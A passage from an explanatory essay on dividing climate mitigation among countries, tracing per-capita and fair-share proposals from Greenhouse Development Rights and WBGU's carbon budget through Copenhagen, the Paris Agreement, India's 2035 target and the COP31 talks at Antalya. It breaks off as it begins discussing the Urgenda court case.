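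The framework also cannot control who pays within a country, because the treaty would bind governments and each would decide for itself how to raise the money. Baer and colleagues said that charging people below the threshold would violate the spirit of the system, but they accepted that a treaty could not prevent it. Equal per-capita shares have the same weakness. However, *Greenhouse Development Rights* (2009), an article in the journal *Ethics, Place and Environment*, points out that the framework counts inequality within countries when it sets the national obligation, which equal per-capita shares do not.

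### Interest without adoption

The framework would have divided the G-77 and China even more openly than India's 1991 proposal had. Baer and colleagues ranked countries by what each would owe for each person above the threshold if climate policy cost 1 per cent of world output in 2010. Qatar ranked first at $1,599, and the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Bahrain and Kuwait also ranked above the United States, which would have owed $762. None of these five countries had a Kyoto target. China would have owed $119.

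The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework called the necessary restructuring "politically impossible" for the time being and said it had at least been unrealistic about both North and South. It proposed a trust-building period until about 2015, in which rich countries would accept legally binding commitments to cut emissions and pay for cuts elsewhere, while developing countries acted voluntarily. This nearly repeated the Berlin Mandate, which the US Senate had already rejected.

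They found some encouragement in the European Commission's plan for dividing a 20 per cent emissions cut among the European Union's members. Under the plan, the 15 older, richer members would cut emissions by 23 per cent from their 2020 baseline and the newer members by 13 per cent. But the plan used average national incomes, ignored past emissions and required much less of the rich. Extended to the rest of the world, it would have required a 31 per cent cut from the United States, whereas Greenhouse Development Rights required about 66 per cent.

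Charities such as Christian Aid and Oxfam supported the work. In 2009 a group of Western and Chinese economists drew on it in *Going Clean*, a report on China's economy that the Greenhouse Development Rights website promoted as a major success. According to the project, Belgium and Sweden invited the authors to brief negotiators at a meeting on equity in Brussels in 2012. The most prominent endorsement came in April 2014 from Yeb Saño, the chief Philippine negotiator, in an interview publicised by Greenhouse Development Rights. Neither the meeting nor the interview committed a government to the proposal. African governments put forward their own "equity reference framework" before the Paris conference.

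### A yardstick for pledges

Greenhouse Development Rights had always presented its framework as a possible standard for judging other proposals, and this became its main use. Its successor, the Climate Equity Reference Project, runs an online calculator in which users choose the threshold, the weights and the year from which emissions count. Greenhouse Development Rights describes the aim as letting people test their own interpretation of the climate convention's principles, rather than producing one correct set of national obligations. That makes the calculator useful in an argument, but a treaty would need one set of numbers, and each government could find settings that suited it.

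The best-known results come from the Civil Society Equity Review, a coalition of trade unions, faith groups and campaign organisations. Its first report, in 2015, compared governments' pledges for the Paris Agreement with their fair shares of the global effort. The coalition counted emissions since 1850 or 1950 instead of 1990, which increased rich countries' shares. It found that the United States and the European Union had each pledged about a fifth of their fair share and Japan about a tenth, while most developing countries had pledged roughly their fair share or more. Later reviews extended the approach to compensation for climate damage and phasing out fossil fuels.

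Part of that contrast comes from the method, which can give a rich country a fair share larger than its total emissions. No domestic target can meet such a share. In 2020 the US Climate Action Network, a coalition of American campaign groups, used the calculator to put the American fair share for 2030 at a cut of 195 per cent from 2005 levels. The United States would cut its own emissions by 70 per cent and pay for cuts in developing countries equivalent to the other 125 per cent. In April 2021 President Biden announced a target of a 50 to 52 per cent cut.

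## Carbon budgets per person and the Copenhagen conference

Equal shares gained their most powerful supporters just as Baer and Athanasiou were giving up on the idea. In 2007 the leaders of India and Germany both called for emissions per person to converge, and two years later Germany's official climate advisers calculated how much each country could emit under a treaty based on equal shares. This support came in time for the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, where governments planned to agree on what would follow the Kyoto targets.

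### Singh's promise and Merkel's proposal

In June 2007 Germany hosted a summit of the G8, a group of large industrial countries, at Heiligendamm, and invited several developing countries. India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, told the meeting that India's greenhouse gas emissions per person were "not going to exceed those of developed countries". Singh repeated the promise a year later in a speech in Japan, *Intervention by Prime Minister Dr Manmohan Singh at Major Economics Meeting* (2008). He added that the quicker developed countries cut their emissions, "the greater the incentive for us to follow".

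Rich countries had complained that India would not accept any limit on its emissions. In April 2008, Singh's climate envoy, Shyam Saran, told Indian business leaders that India had now accepted one. The limit was developed countries' average emissions per person, so it would fall as those countries made cuts. Saran compared the American position, that India and China must accept similar obligations, to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: "I get to keep what I have because I got here first."

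The promise set a very loose limit. In the two-country example, B could promise to stay below A's 6 tonnes a person and still emit up to 2,400 million tonnes a year, three times the limit for the whole world. At the time, India emitted just over 1 tonne of carbon dioxide a person and the European Union about 9. Anjana Pasricha, reporting for Voice of America in February 2008, concluded that the promise essentially meant India would not commit to cuts.

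In both speeches, Singh also ruled out numerical targets for India for now. Joshi and Patel (2009), in *India and climate change mitigation*, concluded that this made the promise not credible, even if it was well meant. They advised India to negotiate to join a binding treaty in about 2020 if it could get a fair deal.

According to The Hindu, Singh said his promise followed from the principle that every person had an "equal entitlement" to the atmosphere. It doesn't really follow, because equal entitlements would hold every country to a level the climate could bear, while Singh's promise held India to whatever level rich countries emitted.

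Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, took the idea further, with a proposal very close to contraction and convergence. On a visit to Japan in August 2007, she suggested that developing countries could increase their emissions per person while industrialised countries cut theirs, until the two met. DW's *New Eco Blueprint* (2007) traced the suggestion to Singh's speech at Heiligendamm. By October Merkel had added a figure, saying that halving world emissions by 2050 would require an average of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide a person. She also wanted each country to receive tradable permits based on its population, according to US Embassy Berlin's *German Climate Change Policy* (2007), a diplomatic cable.

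Germany's president, Horst Köhler, called Merkel's proposal "a way to success" (DBU, *Germany’s Head of State pushes for Kyoto succession protocol*). Britain followed in January 2008, when a joint communiqué by Singh and Gordon Brown described long-term convergence as "an important and equitable principle" that negotiators should seriously consider (Global Dashboard, *Is Brown getting behind Merkel on a convergence-based climate policy?*, 2008).

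The two largest emitters, China and the United States, did not support convergence. American officials preferred targets tied to economic output, which Merkel's advisers thought emerging economies would never accept. Chinese officials were sceptical when Merkel raised convergence with them, as Oneindia (2007) reported from the German delegation. They had good reason to be sceptical, because China emitted 4.6 tonnes a person in 2008 and would have had to cut that by more than half to reach an average of 2 tonnes, while India could have increased its emissions per person by about two thirds.

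### A budget of 110 tonnes a person

In 2009 the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a scientific panel that advises the federal government, used the principle to propose a full per-capita entitlement. It wanted governments to adopt a binding ceiling on carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels up to 2050 and divide it equally among the world's people. The resulting national budgets would also be legally binding.

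WBGU started from a modelling study which found that the world could emit 1,160 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050 and have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Countries had emitted about 350 billion tonnes of that by the end of 2009. WBGU set aside another 60 billion for forest clearing and other changes in land use, which left 750 billion for fossil fuels.

Each person alive in 2010 would get about 110 tonnes to last 40 years, or 2.7 tonnes a year. The table gives the results in billions of tonnes. The last column shows a stricter alternative that WBGU considered but did not recommend.

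| | Share of world population, 2010 | Budget, 2010–2050 | Emissions in 2008 | Years left at 2008 emissions | Budget, 2010–2050, if the count starts in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.6% | 35 | 6.1 | 6 | −56 |
| Germany | 1.2% | 9 | 0.91 | 10 | −0.9 |
| European Union | 7.2% | 54 | 4.5 | 12 | 18 |
| China | 20% | 148 | 6.2 | 24 | 164 |
| India | 18% | 133 | 1.5 | 88 | 156 |
| World | 100% | 750 | 30 | 25 | 600 |

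A country that cuts its emissions in a straight line to zero emits half as much as one that keeps them constant over the same period, so its budget lasts twice as long. Even so, the United States would have had to reach zero in about 11 years or buy allowances. If it took until 2050, it would emit about 122 billion tonnes, 87 billion more than its budget. At $50 a tonne, the extra allowances would cost about $110 billion a year for 40 years.

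Contraction and convergence had reduced such costs by phasing in equal shares over a long transition. WBGU's scheme had no transition, because it applied equal shares to the whole budget from the first year. Countries could choose when to use their tonnes, subject to an independent check on their plans, but they received no extra tonnes for starting their cuts late.

The alternative in the last column counted emissions since 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report and governments could no longer claim ignorance. It also required a 75 per cent chance of staying below 2°C. Under this alternative, the United States, Germany and Russia had already exceeded their budgets and were "carbon-bankrupt", in WBGU's phrase. WBGU thought this politically difficult and suggested that rich countries could pay lump-sum compensation for their past emissions instead.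 But the budget that gave the United States six years was hardly easier to get through the Senate.

WBGU left four choices to negotiators: the first and last years of the budget, the chance of staying below 2°C, and the year of the population count. India and China have opposing interests in the population year. With a budget that starts in 1990, using 1990 populations instead of 2010 ones gives China about 22 billion tonnes more and India about 20 billion less, because India's population was growing faster. At $50 a tonne, each difference is worth at least $1 trillion.

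### Why Copenhagen set no global limit

The Copenhagen Accord of December 2009 contained no carbon budget and no formula for sharing one. Developed countries would each name an emissions target for 2020, and most developing countries would list the actions they intended to take. Centre for Science and Environment's *The State of Negotiations* describes these targets and actions as voluntary and criticizes them for blurring the line between rich and poor countries. The Accord also set a goal of raising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The Accord closely resembled the "pledge and review" approach that India had resisted in 1991.

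WBGU had warned before the conference that pledges could look respectable and still fail. In its scenario, most rich countries promised to cut emissions by 30 per cent, but loopholes for forests, unused Kyoto allowances and foreign projects reduced the real cuts to 10 or 15 per cent, and world emissions in 2020 were 25 to 50 per cent above their 1990 level.

An earlier draft of the Accord included a goal for cutting emissions by 2050, but the final text did not. Environment ministers from Brazil, South Africa, India and China, which negotiate together as the BASIC countries, explained their objection to such goals in 2010, saying that a global goal "should be preceded by the definition of a paradigm for equitable burden sharing". *Equitable access to sustainable development* (Winkler, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2011) attributes leaders' failure to agree on a long-term goal at Copenhagen to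 the lack of such a paradigm.

The two-country example illustrates the ministers' point. If the world agrees to halve its emissions to 500 million tonnes and A offers a seemingly generous cut of 80 per cent, A keeps 120 million tonnes, or 1.2 tonnes a person. B has never agreed to a target, but the global limit and A's pledge together leave it only 380 million tonnes, or 0.95 tonnes a person. B would have to cut its emissions and would end up with less per person than A.

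Winkler and colleagues proposed reversing the calculation, so that developing countries would first state what they could do and rich countries would cover the rest. On their assumptions, industrialised countries would have had to cut emissions to between 52 and 69 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. No rich government had offered anything close to that. A per-capita treaty needs a global limit, but without an agreed way to share one, India and China were safer with no limit at all.

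### From carbon space to sustainable development

India and its partners kept demanding a share of the atmosphere in 2010, but their wording changed within months. The BASIC ministers first said that "equitable access to carbon space must be considered in the context of sustainable development". In Tianjin that October, they made "equitable access to sustainable development" the condition for any global target. The BASIC experts' *Summary of meeting* (2010), from a meeting of academics held there at the same time, still quoted the ministers' earlier request for work on "carbon space".

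The new phrase entered a formal UN decision at Cancún that December, when governments agreed to work towards setting a date for global emissions to peak, based partly on "equitable access to sustainable development". They also adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and gave the Copenhagen pledges a formal place in the UN process.

Carbon space is a quantity, and under WBGU's ceiling India's equal share of it is 133 billion tonnes. Access to sustainable development can't be calculated in the same way, because it could mean tonnes, money, technology or more time. The ministers themselves replaced the first term with the second before rich countries had to ask for the change, most likely because only two of their four countries had experts who wanted to divide the carbon budget by population.

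### Where the four countries disagreed

In February 2011 the ministers asked their experts to work out what the phrase should mean. The resulting report by Winkler and colleagues has a joint chapter and a separate chapter from each country, and presents the researchers' views, not their governments'. For comparison, the last column of the table shows how long each country's budget would have lasted under WBGU's proposal.

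| Experts from | What countries would divide | Basis for the shares | Years left under WBGU's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | The carbon budget for 1850–2049 | Population, minus past emissions | 88 |
| China | The carbon budget for 1850–2049 | Population, minus past emissions | 24 |
| Brazil | The effort of cutting emissions | Contribution to the rise in temperature | 46 |
| South Africa | The effort of cutting emissions | Past emissions, income and level of development | under 20 |

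The Indian and Chinese experts both proposed equal cumulative shares. They counted 965 billion tonnes emitted up to 1999 and another 1,440 billion available until 2049. Industrialised countries had a fifth of the world's people, so they were entitled to about 480 billion tonnes, but they had already emitted about 760 billion. They were overdrawn by about 280 billion tonnes before the new century began. (A future budget of 1,440 billion tonnes gives only an even chance of staying below 2°C, so the two groups accepted a greater risk than WBGU did.)

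Because the overdraft is so large, developing countries cannot get their full share either. By the Indian calculation they were entitled to 1,607 billion tonnes, but only 1,195 billion remained for the whole world. The Indian experts calculated each country's loss and wanted rich countries to compensate for it with money and technology. The Chinese experts emphasised that some developing countries had large unused entitlements, and that any country needing more than its own share could obtain the extra from them. They also wanted to guarantee people in overdrawn rich countries enough emissions for their basic needs. Transfers would suit a country that expected to run short, as China probably did.

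The Brazilian chapter revived the country's 1997 proposal, which divides the effort according to how much each country has warmed the planet. It rejected forecasts of future emissions and proposed updating the shares every five or ten years. By this method, industrialised countries were responsible for 90 per cent of the warming and China for 3 per cent. Counting only emissions, their shares were 74 and 8 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the Brazilian figures stop at 1990 and the others run to 2005.

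South Africa's experts needed forecasts because their method divides up the gap between expected emissions and a safe path, much as Greenhouse Development Rights does. South Africa burned a lot of coal and emitted more than twice WBGU's yearly allowance of 2.7 tonnes per person, so equal shares of the remaining budget would have been very costly for it. Brazil's position is harder to explain by self-interest because its fossil emissions were low, although WBGU's figures leave out emissions from clearing the Amazon.

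The joint chapter recommended a "formula-plus" approach rather than choosing between the methods. Negotiators would take an equitable division as a reference point and then adjust it for national circumstances. Winkler presented the report at the Durban climate conference on 3 December 2011 and, in *Equitable access to sustainable development* (2011), called a principled approach "superior to a purely political approach", meaning pledge and review. Governments had by then been using pledge and review for a year. The report came out just as the Durban talks on a new treaty were intensifying, and EcoEquity, in *BASIC experts* (2011), doubted that most negotiators had time to read it carefully.

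### China passes the European Union

China's emissions per person passed the world average at about the time Merkel made her proposal, so China no longer stood to gain from immediate equal shares. In 2008 it emitted 4.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a person, slightly above the world average of 4.4. During the 2010s it passed the European Union as well. By 2023 fossil fuel emissions were about 14 tonnes a person in the United States, a little over 8 in China, between 5 and 6 in the European Union and about 2 in India, compared with a world average of just under 5.

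China has emitted a little over 10 billion tonnes a year on average since 2010. At that rate, the 148 billion tonnes that WBGU allotted it until 2050 ran out in about 2024. The 164 billion tonnes it would have received if the count had started in 1990 would have lasted only a year or so longer. India has used little more than a quarter of its 133 billion tonnes.

Past emissions therefore matter much more to China than they did in 1991. China had about a fifth of the world's people but produced only about 8 per cent of energy emissions between 1850 and 2005, so if emissions are counted from 1850, as its experts proposed, it has still emitted less than its per-person share. Every year of high emissions narrows that gap. Even a promise like Singh's would now be awkward for China, which would have to cut its emissions per person by about a third to match the European Union's level, whereas India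 could still more than double its emissions.

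## The Paris Agreement and self-chosen national targets

About a week after Winkler presented the BASIC experts' report at the Durban conference in December 2011, governments there decided to negotiate a new climate agreement by 2015. Their decision, the Durban Platform, required the agreement to be "applicable to all Parties", so developing countries could no longer count on the exemption they had won in Berlin in 1995. The text mentioned neither equity nor common but differentiated responsibilities.

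Developing countries still had a legal argument, because the new agreement would come "under the Convention", and Article 3.1 of the convention contains both principles. In Bonn in April 2013, the G-77 and China insisted that negotiators must not reinterpret or rewrite the convention, Raman reports in *Developing countries say no to reinterpretation of climate Convention*. The United States and its allies did not want to revive a 1992 list that exempted China, which had since become the largest emitter.

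### The equity reference framework

African governments proposed a compromise between these positions, called an "equity reference framework". Governments would agree on indicators of fairness and use them to judge each country's offer before it became final. *ADP* (Raman, 2013), a report for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, describes a debate on the idea in Bonn in June 2013. Gambia, speaking for the least developed countries, suggested indicators for historical responsibility, future needs and vulnerability to climate change, and wanted experts to work out the method. South Africa and Kenya supported the framework because they thought self-chosen targets would be too weak.

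The framework was much less than a per-capita entitlement. South Africa described it as non-binding, and none of the framework's supporters in Bonn named population as an indicator. A country whose offer fell short would have faced only criticism.

Ethiopia went further and proposed a global emissions limit, with each country's "emission rights" calculated from its population, national income and emissions since 1751. Countries with rights of zero or less would have to stop using more than their share, and countries with plenty left would get help to develop without fossil fuels. In the two-country example, A would be in the first group and B in the second. Raman records no country speaking in support of the plan.

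Even the milder framework met resistance. The United States called indicators neither useful nor cost-effective and feared that a "divisive exercise" would drive countries away from an agreement meant for everyone. Japan thought fairness was subjective and agreement on indicators unrealistic. Singapore argued that choosing indicators was a political judgement, not a technical one, and that the process might end up rewriting the convention. The European Union would accept indicators for assessing offers but saw no need to negotiate them, and Norway opposed using them mechanically.

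Some large developing countries were also unenthusiastic. At the Warsaw conference that November, India, China, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Malaysia proposed deleting the only reference to equity in one paragraph of the draft, according to Climate Action Network's *Fossil of the Day* (2013), a mock award from a coalition of campaign groups. The campaigners were shocked because India had told the Bonn meeting that equity was the cornerstone of the convention. The most likely explanation is that the paragraph concerned a review of every country's offer. India wanted equity to protect developing countries as a group, but a common standard would have ranked them individually, and Saudi Arabia and China would not have ranked well.

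### Contributions instead of commitments

Climate Action Network's *Warsaw* (2013) had asked the conference for a decision to speed up work on the framework, but governments did not take one. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 16 November 2013* (2013), they also declined to ask the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for figures on historical responsibility, which Brazil and the G-77/China regretted.

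The Warsaw conference produced the "nationally determined contribution", the climate target that each country sets for itself. The term combined what two opposing camps wanted. The United States, Australia and Singapore had argued in Bonn for "nationally determined" targets. China and India would not accept the word "commitments" for developing countries, so the conference settled on "contributions", and neither camp had to accept a target set by others.

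A year later, in Lima, governments dropped the idea of reviewing individual offers before the Paris conference and asked the convention's secretariat only to add them up. More than 180 countries had submitted targets by the end of the conference in December 2015. Kyoto's targets had also been pledges of a kind, but governments had bargained over them in person, whereas they did not negotiate the national targets in Paris.

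### A treaty without a Senate vote

The American constitution shaped the legal form of the agreement. President Obama had no prospect of winning 67 votes in the Senate for binding emission targets. But a president can join some international agreements without a new vote if they rest on existing law and on a treaty the Senate has already approved. The Senate had approved the 1992 convention, so Obama could treat new duties to report and to submit targets as a way of carrying out that treaty, but almost certainly not a binding limit in tonnes.

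A dispute over the wording of developed countries' obligations nearly upset the Paris conference on its last afternoon. The final draft stated that these countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. American lawyers objected because "shall" would have created an obligation that needed the Senate's consent. The French presidency treated the word as a drafting mistake, and a secretariat official read out "should" in a list of technical corrections. Obama accepted the agreement on his own authority in September 2016.

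A per-capita entitlement, which is a limit in tonnes, could not have taken this route.

### What the agreement requires

The table sets out the main provisions on equity and targets, from UNFCCC's *2015 Paris Agreement* (2015).

| Article | Content | Verb | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Countries carry out the agreement in a way that reflects equity and common but differentiated responsibilities | will | Guides interpretation, gives no country a share |
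| 4.1 | World emissions peak as soon as possible, and emissions and removals balance in the second half of the century, on the basis of equity | aim to | A collective aim |
| 4.2, first sentence | Each country prepares, submits and maintains successive targets | shall | Binding on each country |
| 4.2, second sentence | Countries take domestic measures with the aim of achieving their targets | shall | Binding as to effort, not result |
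| 4.3 | Each new target goes beyond the last one and reflects the country's highest possible ambition | will | Weaker wording than "shall", though the International Court of Justice treated it as a legal standard in 2025 |
| 4.4 | Developed countries make absolute cuts across the whole economy, and developing countries move towards such targets over time | should | A recommendation |

Other articles require countries to submit a target every five years, explain it and report on progress. Governments also hold a "global stocktake" every five years, which assesses collective progress "in the light of equity" but does not assess individual countries.

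In these articles, the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances" follows every reference to common but differentiated responsibilities. The United States and China had agreed on that wording in a joint announcement in November 2014. It suited both countries because it left each government to describe its own circumstances, and it suited the United States in particular because it also loosened the link to the 1992 lists.

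Suppose A submits a target of 540 million tonnes a year and B one of 460 million. Their combined emissions would be 1,000 million tonnes, 200 million above the limit of 800 million. Both have done what Article 4.2 requires if they also adopt measures aimed at their targets. The agreement does not determine which of them should cut the extra 200 million. Under equal per-capita shares, A would have to make the whole cut, because its target is 380 million tonnes above its share while B's is 180 million below.

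### The case for the design and the case against it

Defenders of self-chosen targets argue first that they increase participation. The United States said in Bonn that countries are more likely to join an agreement, and to carry it out, if they have designed their own part in it. Nearly every state did join the Paris Agreement. A treaty with binding shares would very probably not have included the United States and China, which together produce about two fifths of the world's carbon dioxide, so the realistic alternative to Paris was a stricter agreement among far fewer emitters.

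Another defence is that the agreement invites public argument about fairness. The essay *Climate Contributions and the Paris Agreement* observes that when a government calls its target "fair" and "ambitious", it exposes the claim to scrutiny. In *Balancing Equity and Effectiveness*, Carlarne (2019) similarly argues that the agreement gives countries a more open forum for taking positions on justice than the old division into two groups did, but concedes that it offers no precise roadmap.

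Scrutiny of national targets requires a standard, which the agreement lacks. Governments acknowledged in the decision adopting the agreement that their first targets would not hold warming below 2°C. A guide in the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law concludes that success therefore depends on later targets becoming stronger. But the rule of progression compares each country only with its own earlier targets, so a country that began with a very weak target can improve on it every five years and still be far behind one that began with a strong target and never changed it. Joining also requires little of a country that can submit a target it expects to meet anyway, so the number of members is weaker evidence of the agreement's effect than its defenders suggest.

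### How governments justify their targets

Equity came up again in the negotiations over the agreement's detailed rules. At Katowice in 2018, India, the Africa Group, the Gulf states and the G-77 and China pressed for rules that would put it into practice, the journalist Nitin Sethi reported in *Business Standard*. They secured a requirement that each country, from its second round of targets, explain how it considers its target "fair and ambitious" in light of its national circumstances. Countries may choose any indicator for this.

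*Entry points for assessing 'fair shares' in national mitigation contributions* (Pelz et al., 2025) examined what governments had written about their targets, without naming the countries. One government called its target fair because it would cut emissions faster than a straight-line path to its goal of net zero by 2050. Another noted that its new target was stronger than its old one. Neither statement refers to any other country, so neither can show that the target is a fair share of a joint effort.

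A third government came closer to basing its argument on equal shares. It wrote that it emitted 3.7 tonnes per person, compared with a world average of 5 and 16.5 for its main trading partner. But it did not calculate how much it should be allowed to emit in future. Any country below the average could make the same comparison, whether it emitted 0.5 tonnes per person or 4.9.

The same government mentioned that it produced only 1.3 per cent of world emissions. An earlier review, which Pelz and colleagues cite, found that a small share of the world total was the most common justification in the first round of targets. This is a poor justification, because fifty countries with 1 per cent each produce half the world's emissions, and a large country could improve its case by splitting in two. Per-capita figures are meant to correct this error.

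Governments disagreed about principles as well as indicators. Tørstad and Sælen (2018), in *Fairness in the climate negotiations*, counted how often countries appealed to three principles in documents from the three years of talks before Paris: responsibility for the problem, capability to act, and rights, meaning an entitlement to emit a certain amount or a need for an exemption. Climate Strategies' summary of the study, *Fairness in the eyes of parties to the Paris Agreement*, reports that capability made up more than 75 per cent of the references by the United States, Canada, Australia and Russia, while most of the references by Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia were to responsibility.

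Per-capita entitlements rest on the principle of rights, which neither camp put first. India had originated the proposal, but by 2015 it based its arguments mostly on past emissions.

Across more than 160 countries, the best predictor of a government's views was whether the 1992 convention listed its country in Annex I. Past emissions and ability to pay mattered less. Tørstad and Sælen still think self-interest explains the pattern, because countries outside Annex I gained from keeping the old division and those inside gained from ending it. Saudi Arabia's preference for responsibility over capability fits this explanation, since it is rich but had no Kyoto target. Counting references to principles records only what governments found useful to say, and a government can invoke a principle it would never accept as a formula.

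### Targets measured against fair shares

The agreement has no test of whether a national target is fair, but researchers have proposed several competing ones. *Equitable mitigation to achieve the Paris Agreement goals* (Robiou du Pont et al., 2017) divides the emissions in the cheapest global paths that meet the temperature goals among countries by five rules: ability to pay, convergence to equal emissions per person, equal cumulative shares, Greenhouse Development Rights, and grandfathering, which keeps each country's share of world emissions constant. China's first target was weaker than all five rules required. India's and the United States' targets were each consistent with two, and the European Union's with three.

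Three of the four largest emitters could each cite a published rule under which their target was fair. The rules differed, which is enough to push the combined targets above the intended total. In the two-country example, A can claim 480 million tonnes under grandfathering, and B can claim 640 million under equal per-capita shares. Each claim is defensible, but together they add up to 1,120 million tonnes, more than the two countries emitted before they agreed to make cuts.

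A follow-up by Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen (2018), *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges*, found that total emissions in 2030 under countries' first targets matched what the world would emit if every country adopted whichever of the five rules was easiest for it. If countries kept choosing this way until 2100, the world would warm by about 2.3°C, even though each had applied its rule to a limit well below 2°C. Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen also calculated how much the world would warm if all countries, each using its own most convenient rule, were as ambitious as a particular country or bloc. Warming would be 2.6°C if they matched India's ambition, 3.2°C if they matched the European Union's, 4°C for the United States' and over 5.1°C for China's.

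These scores depend on counting grandfathering as a rule of equity. Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, object to this and to blending contradictory rules into a single benchmark. A rule that guarantees poor people a minimum cannot be sensibly averaged with one that protects what the rich already emit. Tom Athanasiou, Simon Caney and Peter Singer, who had disagreed about equal shares, all co-authored the paper. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (2025) compared the sources of variation in each country's fair allowance and found that ethical choices have a substantial effect in the short run, the period that current targets cover.

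Pelz and colleagues recommend that a government choose its principle for dividing emissions first and publish each step of the calculation, using the European Union as an example. They start with the 247 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that the world could still emit from 2023 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. They then add the world's emissions since 1990 and subtract those from fuel for international shipping and aviation, which gives about 1,170 billion tonnes for 1990 to 2050. The European Union's share by population was 77.5 billion tonnes, but it had already emitted 113.2 billion by the start of 2023, exceeding its share by 35.7 billion. Reducing its share to reflect its wealth raised the excess to 86.1 billion.

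At $50 a tonne, the smaller overdraft is worth about $1.8 trillion. In 2009 WBGU, also counting from 1990, had calculated that the European Union still had 18 billion tonnes of its entitlement left. After that, the temperature goal became stricter and the European Union kept emitting.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that world greenhouse gas emissions, about 59 billion tonnes in 2019, must fall by about 60 per cent by 2035 to limit warming to 1.5°C, or by about 35 per cent for 2°C. If the remaining emissions were shared equally among the 8.9 billion people expected in 2035, each person could emit 2.7 tonnes that year under the 1.5°C limit, or 4.3 tonnes under the 2°C limit. The next table compares these amounts with three of the latest national targets. The figures are rough, partly because countries treat forests differently and China has not stated the level at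 which its emissions will peak.

| | Target for 2035 | Tonnes per person in 2035 if met |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 66 to 72.5% below 1990 | 3 to 3.5 |
| India | 47% less per unit of GDP than in 2005 | 4 |
| China | 7 to 10% below its peak | 9 to 10 |
| *Equal share, 2°C* | | *4.3* |
| *Equal share, 1.5°C* | | *2.7* |

The European Union and India would both stay within an equal per-capita share of emissions on a 2°C path but exceed it on a 1.5°C path. China would emit at least twice its equal share on either path. A per-capita rule that ignored historical responsibility would now suit Europe fairly well.

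### India's target for 2035

India's new target is to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 47 per cent from the 2005 level, bring the non-fossil share of electricity generating capacity to 60 per cent, and enlarge the carbon sink in forests (government announcement, PMIndia, *Cabinet approves India's Nationally Determined Contribution (2031-2035)*). It does not limit emissions per person or in total. If the economy grows to six times its 2005 size, the GDP-based goal allows emissions to reach 3.2 times their 2005 level (6 × 0.53). The full text, submitted in April 2026, makes the commitments "contingent upon the receipt of due support", including finance (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026).

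Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2026), an assessment by a group of research institutes, translates India's main target into 6.3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2035. It puts India's fair share for 1.5°C at 3.5 billion tonnes. It expects existing policies to bring emissions to only about 4.9 to 5.5 billion tonnes, so India could meet the target without new policies. Kieran Brophy of the data company LSEG, using another method, equates the same target with 1.7°C of warming, a much more favourable result that he attributes partly to India's low emissions per person.

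Indian commentators reply that such ratings leave out past emissions. Mongabay India's *Rethinking India's climate plan through equity, delivery and intent* (2026) cites data showing that the United States has emitted nearly 6.5 times as much carbon dioxide as India since 1750. India has about four times as many people, so the American total is more than 25 times as large per person now alive. This is a good argument for giving India a larger emissions budget, but a weaker defence of a target above what India expects to emit. A country could sell the part of its entitlement it did not need, if a treaty gave it a large one.

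### From Belém to Antalya

At the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, governments disagreed over a plan for moving away from fossil fuels and left it out of the final decision. The same dispute returned at Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the main political text in the final hours because it had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for insisting on language that over 100 developing countries did not support. The two accounts disagree more about who was at fault than about what happened. The main dispute was not about national shares in either year.

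Shares did come up in a smaller negotiation at Antalya, on whether to give countries more guidance about what their targets should contain. The European Union, Britain, Canada, the small island states and the least developed countries wanted future targets to be quantified and comparable. China, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, called comparison "intrusive". India defended each country's right to choose its own target, as did the African Group, whose members had once wanted a common yardstick because self-chosen targets were too weak. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* that Egypt's delegate defended this position by arguing that nobody had defined a target "aligned" with 1.5°C. To define one, the delegate said, governments would first have to establish each country's fair share from its historical responsibility.

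The BASIC ministers had made the same argument against a global goal in 2010. Comparable targets without agreed shares would draw attention to the countries whose emissions were still rising, most of them poor. Rich countries wanted comparable targets without agreed shares, and the talks ended without agreement.

India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, told the conference that "equitable access to the remaining, depleted, carbon budget is non-negotiable" (IANS, *Developed world must discharge climate-finance obligations, says India at COP31*, 2026). This wording was closer to the language of 1991 than "equitable access to sustainable development" had been. But Yadav gave no figure for India's share of the budget. In the same speech he asked that the agreement's work on cutting emissions remain "non-prescriptive", which meant opposing the kind of process that could have measured that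 share.

The United States was by then outside the agreement. It had left in November 2020 under President Trump, returned in February 2021 under President Biden and left again in January 2026. Trump had called the agreement unfair, although the United States had chosen its own target. Each change took only a president's decision, because neither joining nor leaving went through the Senate. The coming withdrawal from the 1992 convention will be harder to reverse. Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention using the Senate's 1992 vote or would need 67 senators again.

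## Population shares in climate court cases

The Paris Agreement gives nobody the power to reject a country's target for being too weak, so campaigners have turned to the courts. To decide whether a government is doing enough, a judge needs some idea of that country's share of the effort, which the treaties do not specify. Since 2019, European judges have considered population figures in several of these cases, but none has ordered a country to keep to its equal per-capita share.

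### The Dutch minimum

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands to make it cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. A district court ordered the cut in 2015. The government, which relied on the European Union's target of 20 per cent, appealed twice. In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide whether the European Convention on Human Rights obliged the state to reach 25 per cent.

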